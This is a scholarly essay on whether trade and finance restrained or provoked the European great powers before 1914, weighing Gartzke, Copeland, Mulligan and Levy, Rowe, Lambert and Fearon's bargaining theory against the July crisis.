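Bloch and Angell both hoped their warnings would change how governments acted. If leaders and voters believe that a war would be ruinous, they may settle their disputes in some other way, and the predicted ruin never comes. The sociologist Robert Merton called a forecast that fails because people act on it a "suicidal prophecy". Bloch wanted experts at The Hague to check his findings, so that governments would stop spending £250 million a year on preparations for war and find another way to settle quarrels. Angell wanted governments to stop believing in conquest. Sir Edward Grey said, in a remark that Angell reprinted, that Angell's book might be true, but that its truth would not influence nations until it had become a commonplace to them.

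Such a warning should be judged by more than whether war came. Bloch forecast what a war would be like if it came, and the fighting of 1914–18 tested that forecast in detail. His hope that governments would take notice was a separate forecast about persuasion, and it failed. The date of the war is little help in judging him, because he gave neither a date nor any odds.

The predictions would be easier to compare if they had been stated as probabilities. Forecasters today often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Jordan's "never", read as a probability of zero, scores 1, the worst possible result. If "extremely likely" means 80 per cent, Angell's letter of 1913 scores 0.04. But a single event is a poor test. A chance of only 5 per cent a year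 from 1900 implies a 54 per cent chance of a great war by the end of 1914 (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54). Yet until July of that year, each crisis that passed without one would have seemed to confirm Jordan's view.

A weakness of conditional warnings is that the writer can always claim to have been right, either because the warning kept the peace or because nobody listened. A fairer test is to look at what people who accepted the argument did. Esher accepted it and went on supporting the fleet. Angell himself spent the last days of peace campaigning to keep Britain out of the war. In *Peace and War in Europe*, a writer who had been preparing lectures for Oxford recalled thinking in the spring of 1914 that the danger was already beginning to disappear, because Russia's economy had grown so fast that an attack on Russia and France had become "quite too foolish a policy" for Germany.

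## Did trade and finance restrain the powers before 1914?

The Oxford lecturer was wrong about Germany, but by 1914 the great powers had gone forty-three years without fighting one another in Europe, despite several crises that could have led to war. Their trade and lending grew for most of that time. If commerce helped to keep the peace, Montesquieu and Cobden were partly right, and a restraint that had usually worked failed in 1914. But the long peace and the growth of trade may have had little to do with each other.

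### Two ways in which commerce might prevent war

The older explanation is that war interrupts trade, so each side loses profits or has to find worse customers and suppliers. This loss, the opportunity cost of war, grows with the amount two states trade, so states that trade more with each other should be less likely to fight.

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, argue that this reasoning overlooks the rival, which can exploit a state's reluctance to fight. In their example, two states dispute $100 and have equal chances of winning a war. War would cost the first state $20 and the second anywhere from nothing to $40, but only the second state knows its own cost. The first state offers $30, which the second prefers to war if its cost is $20 or more, so the chance of war is one in two. If the states also trade, and each gains $10 from this as long as they stay at peace,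 the second state has more to lose from war. But the first state knows this and cuts its offer to $20. The second state still accepts only if its cost of war is $20 or more, so the chance of war remains one in two.

This result depends on the first state making a poor offer. Without trade, it would do better to offer $40. Three-quarters of its possible opponents would accept, and its expected return would rise from $50 to $52.50. With trade, its best offer is still $40, but now every possible opponent accepts, so the chance of war falls from one in four to zero. The first state would also lose $10 of trade in a war, so it is less willing to risk a lower offer. Opportunity costs can therefore reduce the risk of war even when each side tries to exploit the other's reluctance.

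Gartzke and his co-authors put more weight on signalling. Any government can threaten war, so its rival can't easily tell whether it is bluffing. A government that accepts a financial loss during a dispute shows that it cares about the outcome, since a bluffer would be less willing to accept one. The rival can then offer better terms before fighting starts. On this view, trade and investment help prevent war because they let governments show resolve by accepting economic losses instead of fighting.

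They tested this on pairs of states between 1951 and 1985, so their results are only indirect evidence about 1914. In their full model, a typical neighbouring pair had a 1.05 per cent chance each year of starting a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. The chance fell to 0.28 per cent when foreign investment and openness to capital were both one standard deviation higher. Missing investment data cut the sample from about 21,000 yearly observations to 2,133. They counted disputes but did not observe the signals themselves. They credit signalling because they think opportunity costs would have had no effect, but the example above does not support that view.

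### The Agadir crisis

Their prewar example is the Moroccan crisis of 1911. France sent troops to Fez, and Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir and demanded compensation. When negotiations broke down in July, French and British lenders began withdrawing money from German banks. By September Germany was in a financial crisis that threatened its ability to exchange marks for gold. In November it recognised a French protectorate over Morocco.

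The withdrawals put pressure on Berlin, but they are a doubtful example of signalling. Many of the lenders were private banks protecting their own money, and they would have wanted it out of Berlin however resolute their governments were. Britain had also sent a more traditional signal in July, when David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, warned in a speech that Britain would not let others ignore its interests. The historian L. C. F. Turner attributed the German retreat to the loss of French loans, the weakness of the German navy, and the fact that neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia cared much about Morocco. Turner added that German financiers called for an easing of tension, which is closer to the opportunity-cost explanation. Germany also received part of the French Congo in return for backing down.

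### Crises in the west and the east

In *Trading on Preconceptions*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) give the most detailed defence of commerce's record before the war. They object to judging interdependence by July 1914 alone, because a restraint that makes war less likely will still fail sometimes, and anyone who picks a case because war broke out will find a failure. They therefore compare crises from 1871 to 1913 in two parts of Europe. The more integrated part consisted mainly of Britain, France and Germany, with Russia linked to them by trade and loans. The less integrated part consisted of Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire, the Balkan states that had broken away from Ottoman rule, and Russia again.

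Their main measure is a given partner's share of a state's total foreign trade. In 1913 this averaged 10.3 per cent among Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia, and 5 per cent among the eastern states. Trade volume differed far more, averaging $290 million for each western pair and $17 million for each eastern one. The table lists the main crises they discuss.

| Years | Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
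| **More integrated** | | |
| 1893 | Britain and France over Siam | Britain persuaded Siam to give up territory |
| 1898 | Britain and France at Fashoda, on the upper Nile | French troops withdrew |
| 1904 | Britain and Russia, after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats | Britain did not retaliate |
| 1905 | France and Germany over Morocco | Germany backed down at a conference |
| 1911 | France and Germany over Morocco | Germany accepted French control |
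| **Less integrated** | | |
| 1876–78 | Serbia and Montenegro, then Russia, against Turkey | War |
| 1885 | Serbia and Bulgaria | War |
| 1897 | Greece and Turkey | War |
| 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary against Serbia and Russia over Bosnia | Russia and Serbia backed down |
| 1912–13 | Balkan states against Turkey, then against one another | Two wars |

Gartzke and Lupu are right that the western powers had the means and the motives to fight. France wanted its lost provinces back, and the French and German general staffs kept detailed plans for invading each other. But every war in the eastern half of the table had a Balkan state or the Ottoman Empire on at least one side. Austria-Hungary and Russia each did only about 4 per cent of their trade with the other and quarrelled repeatedly over the Balkans, yet they stayed at peace until 1914. The table therefore fits another explanation equally well,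 that great powers avoided fighting one another, however much they traded, and were less careful with weaker neighbours.

The western disputes in the table were also mostly about distant colonies, while the eastern ones concerned the borders and sometimes the survival of the states involved. Alsace-Lorraine is the best counterexample, since it was a vital issue between two economically integrated powers, France and Germany, and did not lead to war for more than forty years. But France was the weaker of the two and had no great-power ally until 1894.

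Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation in a small number of cases. They do not trace individual decisions to see whether leaders held back for fear of losing trade. They add that such evidence would be hard to find, because a leader who valued trade might have avoided the crisis and left no record of the reason.

The largest trade flow in their data, between Germany and Russia, is the hardest to reconcile with their argument. The two countries exchanged goods worth $670 million in 1913, which was 45 per cent of Russia's trade and 14 per cent of Germany's. In August 1914 they became the first great powers to go to war with each other.

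### How the alliances carried an eastern war west

Gartzke and Lupu attribute this to the alliances. In 1909 Germany threatened war over Bosnia, and Russia gave way. During the First Balkan War, Germany declined to back Austria-Hungary's ambitions, and Russia told the French that it would not fight even if Austria attacked Serbia. Each retreat kept the peace but made that country's next threat less believable, especially because everyone could see how much Germany and Russia would lose by fighting.

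Germany and Russia both responded by binding themselves more closely to allies that had less to lose. Germany decided that Austria-Hungary must never again doubt its support, and Russia resolved not to fail Serbia again. These commitments made their threats more credible, but also gave Vienna and Belgrade more influence over whether Germany and Russia would fight. In July 1914 each expected the other to back down, as it had before. Berlin expected that firm support for Austria-Hungary would keep Russia out, while the Russians expected that firmness would check Austria-Hungary and deter Germany.

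On this account, interdependence made the crisis more dangerous as well as more costly, because a government that obviously wants to avoid war encourages its rivals to push harder. The sequence of retreats and tighter commitments supports that part of the argument. But Gartzke and Lupu go too far when they say that the alliances gave weaker states control of German and Russian foreign policy. Germany chose to give Austria-Hungary a blank cheque on 5 July and then urged it to act quickly. Serbia accepted nearly all of the Austrian demands, so it was hardly dragging Russia into war.

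### Trading with future enemies

Gowa and Hicks (2015), in *Commerce and Conflict*, also deny that 1914 refutes the theory that trade promotes peace, but for a different reason. They accept that the enemies of 1914 had been major trading partners and ask how much losing that trade cost them.

Germany traded heavily with the countries it eventually fought. By Keynes's figures for 1913 in *The economic consequences of the peace*, they supplied about 60 per cent of its imports, or about 44 per cent without the United States, which stayed neutral until 1917. Keynes wrote that the same countries, including the United States, bought more than half of Germany's exports. But German exporters had been finding customers elsewhere. Econbrowser's *Trends in German Trade on the Eve of World War I* (2024) reproduces figures from July 1914 in which the share of German exports going to the British Empire,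 Russia, France and Italy fell from 48.1 per cent in 1900 to 38.0 per cent in 1911. Their share of German imports hardly changed.

Using new trade data, Gowa and Hicks found that the belligerents replaced much of their lost trade with other partners, which was less efficient but cost little compared with the rest of the war. They conclude that trade deters a state less when that state can easily find other markets. Germany replaced some of its lost trade through neutral countries. Exports from New York to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million within about a year, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade of Germany*, while American exports to Scandinavia and the Netherlands rose sharply. Dutch farmers sold their produce to Germany, and the Dutch imported food to replace it. According to 1914-1918-online, this food may have made up as much as 28.5 per cent of German imports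 by value in the first half of 1916.

The comparison with the war's other costs is a weak test, since those costs included more than nine million dead soldiers. It also relies on information that leaders did not have when they chose war in 1914. German planners expected Britain to blockade their ports and ignore the rights of neutrals, which would cut Germany off from most of the world. The younger Moltke, chief of the general staff, dropped an earlier plan to march through the Netherlands, partly to keep the country as a "windpipe" for German trade. But if German leaders expected to lose most of their overseas trade and chose war anyway, cheap substitutes cannot fully explain why trade failed to deter them.

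States at war often keep trading with each other, although the opportunity-cost argument also assumes that they stop. Gartzke and his co-authors cite a study by Katherine Barbieri and Jack Levy that found frequent trade between enemies, and the political scientist Mariya Grinberg has more recently reached a similar conclusion. A government may keep buying something that its own factories cannot make, or selling goods that would do little for the enemy's army during the war. In 1915, for example, British officials negotiated through Switzerland to trade rubber for German binoculars, which the British army badly needed. When such trade continues, peacetime figures overstate the cost of war. It was a minor exception between Britain and Germany, though, because in 1915 Britain and France banned all goods going to or from Germany.

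### What the statistical studies found

Trade grew in the late nineteenth century even as many European governments raised tariffs to protect their farmers and manufacturers, because transport became cheaper. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney therefore looked at tariffs instead of the volume of trade. In a sample of thirty-two states between 1865 and 1914, they found that states with lower tariffs took part in fewer militarised disputes. They argue that protection strengthens the groups at home that gain from an aggressive foreign policy. They also point out that Germany and Russia raised tariffs against each other before they went to war.

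Gartzke and Lupu build on this work but avoid tariffs as a measure, because they think governments raise tariffs for some of the same reasons they go to war. The sample also counts mere threats and clashes far from Europe as disputes, so it cannot explain why six particular powers did or did not fight a general war. Britain, which had the freest trade of the six, joined the war within days.

By contrast, Barbieri's study of 1870 to 1938 found that states were more likely to have disputes when they traded heavily with each other relative to their total trade. Gartzke and other critics attributed this result to her measure, which makes a poor country that trades only with its neighbour look highly dependent even if it trades very little. But the same criticism applies to Gartzke and Lupu's figures for 1913, which are also shares of total trade because national income data are missing for many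 of the states. Barbieri's period also includes the 1920s and 1930s, after the war had changed Europe's borders and trade. Neighbours also tend to trade more and quarrel more. Michael Ward, Randolph Siverson and Xun Cao allowed for geography and for links between disputes, and found no relationship between trade and conflict in either direction.

These correlations also don't show whether trade led to peace or peace led to trade. Firms may avoid countries where they expect a war, so two states could trade little because they are hostile. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated both effects together and found better evidence that conflict reduces trade than that trade reduces conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that earlier work of this kind had not properly allowed for the size and power of states. Once they did so, they found that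 trade promoted peace and that conflict also reduced trade.

Conflict clearly reduced trade between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. In 1906, after Serbia had increased its imports from France and formed a customs union with Bulgaria, Austria-Hungary stopped buying Serbian livestock. Serbia found other customers, and trade between the two neighbours collapsed in the dispute, known as the Pig War. Gartzke and Lupu may be right that the lack of trade was one reason why nothing restrained the two countries in 1914, but a political quarrel had caused that lack of trade.

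### What bond prices showed

Bond prices are useful evidence of what informed people expected, because investors stood to lose money if they misjudged the risk of war. In *Political risk and the international bond market*, Ferguson (2006) compared prices with commentary in the financial press. He found that bond prices in London reacted far less to political news after 1880 than in the roughly four decades before. Investors still saw war as harmful. The editors of The Economist, whom Ferguson quotes, thought it obvious that a great war would force governments to borrow heavily and push up interest rates.

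Even the assassination at Sarajevo barely moved stock and bond prices. According to MoneyWeek's *Prepare for financial meltdown*, which reports Ferguson's argument, investors recognized the danger only about three weeks later, when Austria-Hungary made its demands on Serbia. Ferguson (2008) concludes in *Earning from History* that the war caught investors off guard.

However, bond prices are an imprecise measure of a small risk. Suppose investors expected a war to cut the price of a bond by a quarter, roughly what happened to British government bonds by 1917. If they raised their estimate of the chance of war from 5 to 15 per cent, the price would fall by only 2.5 per cent. Calm markets in early July suggest that investors thought war unlikely, but they may still have thought it a real possibility.

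The delay also kept finance from restraining any government when it mattered most. Berlin's promise to Vienna on 5 July was secret, and so was the meeting on 19 July at which Austro-Hungarian ministers approved the final text of the ultimatum, so investors could not react to either. In 1911 lenders had been able to put pressure on Germany for several months, but in 1914 only nine days passed between the ultimatum and Germany's declaration of war on Russia.

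### The bankers' appeals

Once bankers understood the danger, many tried to stop the war. The historian Joachim Remak, whom Gartzke and Lupu quote, counted businessmen on all sides "among the strongest advocates of peace" in 1914. On 31 July Lord Rothschild, head of the Rothschild bank in London, asked The Times to soften its calls for British intervention, but the newspaper refused. The next day Walter Cunliffe, governor of the Bank of England, told Lloyd George that the City's financiers and merchants opposed entering the war.

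This is good evidence against the theory that bankers and arms-makers wanted a European war, but it also shows that the City had little influence once the question was about alliances and invasion. Most of the British cabinet was also reluctant to fight until Germany threatened Belgium. The City's fear of war may even have made Germany harder to deter. German leaders hoped that Britain would stay neutral, partly to protect its commerce, and London's financiers were asking their government to stay out.

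## How economic dependence gave states reasons to arm and fight

Economic dependence may have weakened deterrence in the last days of peace, and some scholars argue that it also helped to bring on the war. The historian William Mulligan has developed this view most fully, partly in work with the political scientist Jack Levy. In *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, Mulligan and Levy (2019) accept that interdependence restrained the great powers for forty years, because their leaders feared that even a short, victorious war would bring economic disaster and unrest at home. But governments that were reluctant to fight still competed through loans, trade treaties and teams of military advisers. Some had much more economic influence than others, and those that kept losing this competition turned back to their armies.

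### Loans as a tool of foreign policy

Foreign investment grew from 7 per cent of world output in 1870 to 20 per cent in 1913, and France used it most deliberately for political ends. During the first Moroccan crisis, in 1905–06, the French government made a loan to Russia conditional on Russian support against Germany. In 1912 and 1913 it tied further loans to railways in Russian Poland, which would carry troops towards the German frontier. Loans to the Balkan states often obliged them to buy weapons from a particular manufacturer. Debtors had some bargaining power too, since a Russian default would have ruined many French investors, but France usually had more.

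Shortly before the war, Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the German chancellor, wrote that nations had turned from "hard bodies into porous masses", and that their goods, capital and ideas now competed all over the world. He thought this kind of contest favoured Britain and France. Mulligan and Levy agree, and rank Germany a little behind those two countries, with Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy last.

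### The German panic of 1911

Germany was a rich country with a vulnerable banking system. Its central bank, the Reichsbank, had to hold coin or bullion worth at least a third of the notes it issued, and according to 1914-1918-online its gold reserves were small compared with France's. At that legal minimum, the bank had to withdraw three marks of notes for every mark of gold it lost, so even a modest outflow could tighten credit across the country.

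During the Agadir crisis, investors were already worried about an economic downturn when talks between Paris and Berlin stalled at the end of August, and the withdrawals of foreign money then became a panic. On 9 September a wave of selling hit the Berlin stock exchange. Savers in Cologne, Essen and other towns rushed to withdraw their deposits, and people asked newspaper offices whether the army had mobilised. A cable in the Evening Post's *Money Withdrawn from Berlin* (1911) reported that the Russian government was removing the proceeds of its last loan, and that French financiers thought the best way to prevent a conflict was "through the pocket". Soon afterwards the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, softened his position.

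The panic probably hastened the settlement, but whether it decided the terms is less clear. *A Vehement Address*, a report from Berlin, said the panic had subsided by 12 September. It also described German proposals that asked for no special rights in Morocco, only for security against a French monopoly of public works, mining and trade. The president of the Pan-German League, a nationalist pressure group, was already denouncing the surrender of Morocco. Germany had therefore given up much of its claim within days of the worst selling, and perhaps before it.

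In 1912 the German parliament passed a bill that enlarged the army by about 29,000 men, after more than a decade in which the navy had come first. Mulligan and Levy attribute the bill partly to French financial pressure. A larger army could make Germany harder to coerce in the next crisis, though it could not stop a bank run. France and Russia enlarged their own forces in turn. But a much larger German increase, of more than 130,000 men, followed in 1913 without any new flight of capital. The main reason was Turkey's defeat in the First Balkan War, which had strengthened Serbia and left Austria-Hungary less able to help Germany against Russia.

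Germany also took the more obvious precaution of collecting gold. A newspaper item headed *Kaiser Kept Eye on Banks* repeats a story from the Paris paper *Le Temps*, in which the Kaiser asked the president of the Reichsbank whether German banks could pay their depositors if a grave crisis broke out the next day. The president said it would mean bankruptcy, and the Kaiser told him to have a different answer next time. The story is hearsay, but the reserves did grow. A British wartime speech on the website The Lonsdale Battalion gives these figures for gold in the Reichsbank each January:

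| Year | Gold | Increase over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | £30 million | |
| 1911 | £36 million | 20% |
| 1912 | £40 million | 11% |
| 1913 | £45 million | 13% |
| 1914 | £60 million | 33% |

The speaker wanted to show that Germany had been preparing for war since Agadir, but his figures don't fit that claim well, because the reserve had grown faster in the year before the crisis than in either of the next two years. Other German preparations were older still. The state loan offices that opened in August 1914 followed an 1891 plan, according to 1914-1918 Online's *War Finance and Monetary Consequences*. *Networks and financial war* (2020) traces improvements in German central banking to the American panic of 1907. German officials were already worried before Agadir, and the crisis made that worry more urgent.

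### Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia

Italy invaded Libya, then an Ottoman possession, in September 1911. Italian companies had tried to gain influence there and failed, which Mulligan and Levy consider one reason for the invasion. The war weakened the Ottoman Empire and so encouraged the Balkan states to attack it the following year.

Their victories alarmed Austria-Hungary, which tried an economic response first. On 30 October 1912 the foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, proposed a customs union that would bind Serbia to the Austro-Hungarian economy and, he hoped, secure "peaceful co-existence for a long time". But Serbia had found other customers during the Pig War and did not want to become dependent again. Britain and France also opposed the plan. Austria-Hungary had little money to offer and was borrowing in the United States at 6½ per cent.

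By early December the plan had failed. On 5 December Emperor Franz Joseph mobilised 27,000 troops on the southern border, and two days later Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf returned as chief of the general staff. Conrad had lost the post a year earlier after demanding a preventive war against Italy, one started because the attacker expects to be weaker later. In 1913 Berchtold twice threatened force in disputes over Albania's borders.

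Russia had a similar experience in Constantinople, where a German general, Otto Liman von Sanders, arrived late in 1913 to reform the Ottoman army. The city was close to the straits through which Russia shipped most of its grain. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, asked France to threaten the Ottomans with a financial boycott. The French refused because German lenders would have taken their place. Sazonov then failed to get a Russian seat on the council that managed the Ottoman debt. In February 1914 he chaired a conference on how Russia might seize the straits if the Ottoman Empire collapsed, and in April the Tsar agreed to strengthen Russian forces in the Black Sea and the Caucasus.

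It is hard to tell how much these economic failures mattered, because military dangers arose at the same time. Serbian troops reached the Adriatic in late November 1912, so Vienna had reason to move soldiers regardless of the customs union. The best evidence for Mulligan and Levy's argument is that Conrad accepted the customs union in October as a legitimate way to contain Serbia, and demanded war again only when it failed. The evidence on Russia is weaker, because some historians regard the February conference as routine contingency planning.

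Mulligan (2026) argues in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* that none of the leaders who took these decisions wanted a general war, but that together they militarised the economic ties that had helped keep the peace. Mulligan and Levy think a little local success for Austria-Hungary or Russia might have reversed the trend. If so, economic dependence made war more likely but not inevitable.

### Fear of losing trade

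The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that leaders' expectations of future trade decide whether dependence leads to peace or to war. A state that expects trade to continue has a strong reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to lose markets or raw materials may fight while it is still strong.

McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, discuss Copeland's later book of the same name, which illustrates the theory with a simple example. A state produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If it specialises for foreign markets and then loses them, it produces only 85, because it has factories and farms suited to customers it no longer has. Let *p* be the chance that trade continues. Expected output under peace is then:

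110*p* + 85(1 − *p*) = 85 + 25*p*

Suppose fighting for secure markets would leave the state with the equivalent of 95 units, after the costs of war. It then prefers peace if *p* is above 0.4 and war if *p* is below 0.4. Two states with the same trade today but different values of *p* may therefore behave in opposite ways, which would help explain why studies of current trade volumes disagree.

Copeland applied this to Germany, which needed foreign ore, food and customers. From the 1890s German leaders saw the United States, Russia and France protect their markets with tariffs, and from 1903 Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for Britain to put tariffs around its empire. In Copeland's view, the fear of losing trade encouraged Germany to build a fleet and seek colonies, which antagonised Britain.

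The timing fits this explanation poorly. British voters rejected Chamberlain's programme in 1906, Britain still had free trade in 1914, and German exports reached a record in 1913. Mulligan and Levy point out that many German political and business leaders in 1913 and 1914 expected continued peace and trade to strengthen their country. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes reportedly said in 1911 that three or four more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. Copeland's theory fits Germany's trade with Russia better. In 1904 Germany had used Russia's weakness during the war with Japan to get favourable terms in a commercial treaty. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1917, when Russia would be much stronger.

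Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, doubts that Copeland's theory is as new as Copeland suggests, because the opportunity cost of war was always a future loss: war cannot take away trade that has already happened. Gartzke also sees a problem with combining this cost with a concern for relative power. If both sides correctly foresee that trade will strengthen one of them more, the other has a reason to object to it, however reliable the trade is. If they foresee different things, whether they fight depends on their beliefs, and Copeland does not say enough about where those beliefs come from.

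Gartzke also raises a serious objection to Copeland's choice of cases. Copeland studied forty periods of crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, mostly involving rival states, but trade may prevent states from becoming rivals in the first place. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, gives the example of Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela. Copeland's method leaves out their relations after the dispute because no further crisis followed.

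Patrick Shea, another reviewer, objects that the fall to 85 would not last, because a state cut off from trade can rebuild the industries it gave up and return to 100. If it recovered three units a year, the recovery would take five years and the state would lose 45 units in total, less than half a year's output. That loss is a poor reason to start a great war, but it matters much more if the state expects an attack during those five years. Copeland's theory therefore depends on military fears that would be dangerous even without trade.

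### The price of soldiers

*The Tragedy of Liberalism* (Rowe 2005) connects trade to war through the labour market. It starts from the standard economic result that trade raises the income of whatever a country has in abundance and lowers the income of whatever is scarce there. Western Europe had many workers and little land compared with the Americas, so cheap imported grain raised real wages and reduced rents. Armies also needed workers, so higher wages made soldiers more expensive. A government with a fixed budget can afford only four-fifths as many soldiers if the cost of each rises by a quarter.

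Rowe argues that such limits on armies made it harder for states to deter an attack. Governments became more dependent on allies, and any state that the world economy constrained less looked more threatening. On this view, globalisation did restrain military power, as liberals had hoped, and that restraint contributed to the war.

Rowe's argument fits Britain best. Its volunteer army had to compete with civilian employers, so recruiting was harder when jobs were plentiful. In August 1914 Britain could immediately send only a handful of divisions to France, too few to make Germany abandon its plan. The argument is weaker for the continental powers, which could conscript men without paying them a market wage. They still had to raise taxes and take workers from farms and factories, but politics also affected the size of their armies. Before 1912 German generals resisted a larger army partly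 because it would need recruits from socialist cities and officers from the middle class. Continental governments still found the men when they became frightened enough, despite rising wages. If soldiers had become more expensive everywhere, attackers would also have had fewer of them.

### Britain's plans for economic warfare

Britain was in the best position to use interdependence as a weapon. Its shipowners owned more than two-fifths of the world's steam tonnage, London banks financed much of the world's trade, and British companies ran most of the undersea telegraph cables. Using control of such services to coerce those who depend on them is now called weaponised interdependence.

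The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the British Admiralty planned to bring down Germany's credit system by suddenly denying the country ships, insurance, loans and communications. He distinguishes this economic warfare from a blockade, which slowly deprives an enemy of food and materials. By Lambert's account, ministers endorsed the plan in 1912 and began to carry it out in August 1914, but retreated within weeks because it damaged British trade and the United States protested.

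Historians broadly agree that British planners studied Germany's economic weaknesses, but disagree about whether the government had adopted a plan for a quick victory. Mulligan and Levy argue against Lambert using his own research. In 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on strategy, concluded that financial pressure on Germany might succeed, but only in a long war that would also undermine the British economy. The historian Alan Kramer also criticises the short-war thesis, and Matthew Seligmann doubts that Britain had any agreed grand strategy before 1914.

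The critics are more persuasive on how far ministers had committed themselves. Lloyd's underwriters had told a government inquiry that they would honour their policies on German ships that the Royal Navy captured, so British insurers would have compensated the enemy. The financial panic of 1914 showed how much London could lose when foreigners stopped paying their debts. According to Engelsberg Ideas' review of Mulligan's book, Britain could use its central position against an enemy only by endangering the system that made it powerful.

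The plans were secret, so their details cannot have driven German policy. But German leaders already expected a blockade, which gave them a reason to prepare for war and, as Copeland would expect, to want resources that no foreign navy could cut off.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All of these explanations predict that dependent states will arm, so the growth of armies after 1911 does not show which is right. Cases in which a state had economic or military trouble, but not both, are more useful. Italy went to war in Libya after an economic setback but no military threat there, which supports Mulligan and Levy. But Italian leaders also wanted prestige and feared that another power would take the territory if they waited. Germany's 1913 army bill followed a military setback but no financial one and was several times larger than the 1912 bill, so strategic fear seems to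 have been Germany's stronger motive.

Copeland's theory would gain support if German leaders' private papers, especially their discussions of the Russian treaty, showed that their fears about trade grew before 1914 and made them more willing to fight. To support Rowe's theory, historians would need to find war ministers who wanted more men but settled for fewer because of wages or lost output, and rivals who noticed the shortage and became bolder. Lambert's case depends on whether ministers approved the attack on German credit as a way to win the war or only as one option among several.

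Economic and military concerns are hardest to separate in Germany's fear of Russia. Russia's railways, paid for partly with French loans, carried grain to market and troops to the frontier. A German minister who worried about them could have been thinking of trade, finance or invasion. The surviving German discussions from the months before the war are mostly about how many soldiers the railways would carry, and how soon.

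## Why the prospect of ruin did not stop the war of 1914

Fear of Russia gave German leaders a motive for war, but it does not explain why the two sides failed to settle. If both expect war to harm them badly, some division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treats the failure to reach such a settlement as the central puzzle about war. He sets aside two possible explanations, that leaders are irrational and that their soldiers and taxpayers suffer in their place, and asks how governments that weigh the harm properly could still end up fighting.

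### Room for a settlement

In Fearon's example, two states can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range. More generally, if one state would win with probability *p*, and war costs it *a* and its rival *b* as fractions of the stakes, the first state's share can lie anywhere between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

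The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for compromise. Bloch's forecast of ruin therefore widens the range. Angell's case against conquest widens it too, because Fearon measures the losses from a war against what a state hopes to win, and even a mild war isn't worth fighting if victory brings very little.

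At least one settlement was within reach in July 1914. On the morning of 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum, decided there was no longer any reason for war, and suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy only Belgrade and hold it until Serbia kept its promises. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed something similar the next day. Such a settlement would have given Vienna a visible success while allowing Serbia to survive. But the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not send the Kaiser's idea to Vienna until late on the night of 28 July, after Austria-Hungary had declared war, and he told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back.

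In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg finds it "astonishing how little attention was given" to the terms of a possible settlement. He includes Russia and France, since neither seriously looked for a way to punish Serbia while leaving it independent.

Some disputes seem to be over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne claimed by two princes. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because governments can usually offer money or concessions on something else. Robert Powell goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that two states could always draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. The two remaining explanations for Fearon's puzzle are that governments hide what they know or that they cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain.

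### Warnings that Berlin did not believe

If both states in Fearon's example are certain of winning, each values a war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, and they could ask each other how determined they are. Fearon therefore considers why German leaders did not ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. He answers that the Germans would have had no reason to believe the reply, since a bluffer would have said the same thing.

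The German documents fit this account. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that he thought there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German government had already decided that such warnings were bluster. When the ambassador in London reported on 26 July that Britain might join France and Russia, Bethmann worried that the British and French might be promising Russia their support as a bluff, without understanding that for Germany mobilisation meant war.

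Bethmann also hid how firmly he supported Vienna, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor and risked British goodwill and the support of the Social Democrats at home. He therefore avoided asking London direct questions and pretended to go along with Grey's plan for a conference. Fearon thinks this is one reason Grey did not bluntly warn Germany until 29 July, when it was already much harder for Austria-Hungary or Germany to back down.

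Bloch expected the horror of a great war to keep governments well away from one, but that horror also made war a more powerful threat. A government can make its threat more believable by doing something a bluffer would be afraid to do because it might bring on war, such as mobilising its army. Trachtenberg adds that governments make painful concessions only when war seems close, so each has a reason to hold out until the danger is greatest. Letting the risk of war rise so that the other side gives way is known as brinkmanship. Trachtenberg thinks this tactic can explain why Germany showed real interest in a political solution only at the very end, without assuming that it had wanted war all along.

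German war plans left little time to avert war in a crisis. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, the younger Moltke had in 1913 cancelled the alternative plan to deploy in the east, so Germany could not fight Russia without attacking France first. He had also given up the route through the Netherlands, and the narrower path through Belgium required his troops to seize the fortress of Liège almost at once. Russian ministers could regard their own mobilisation as a warning that still left time to talk, but it set off a German timetable that began with an invasion.

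### When waiting looks worse than fighting

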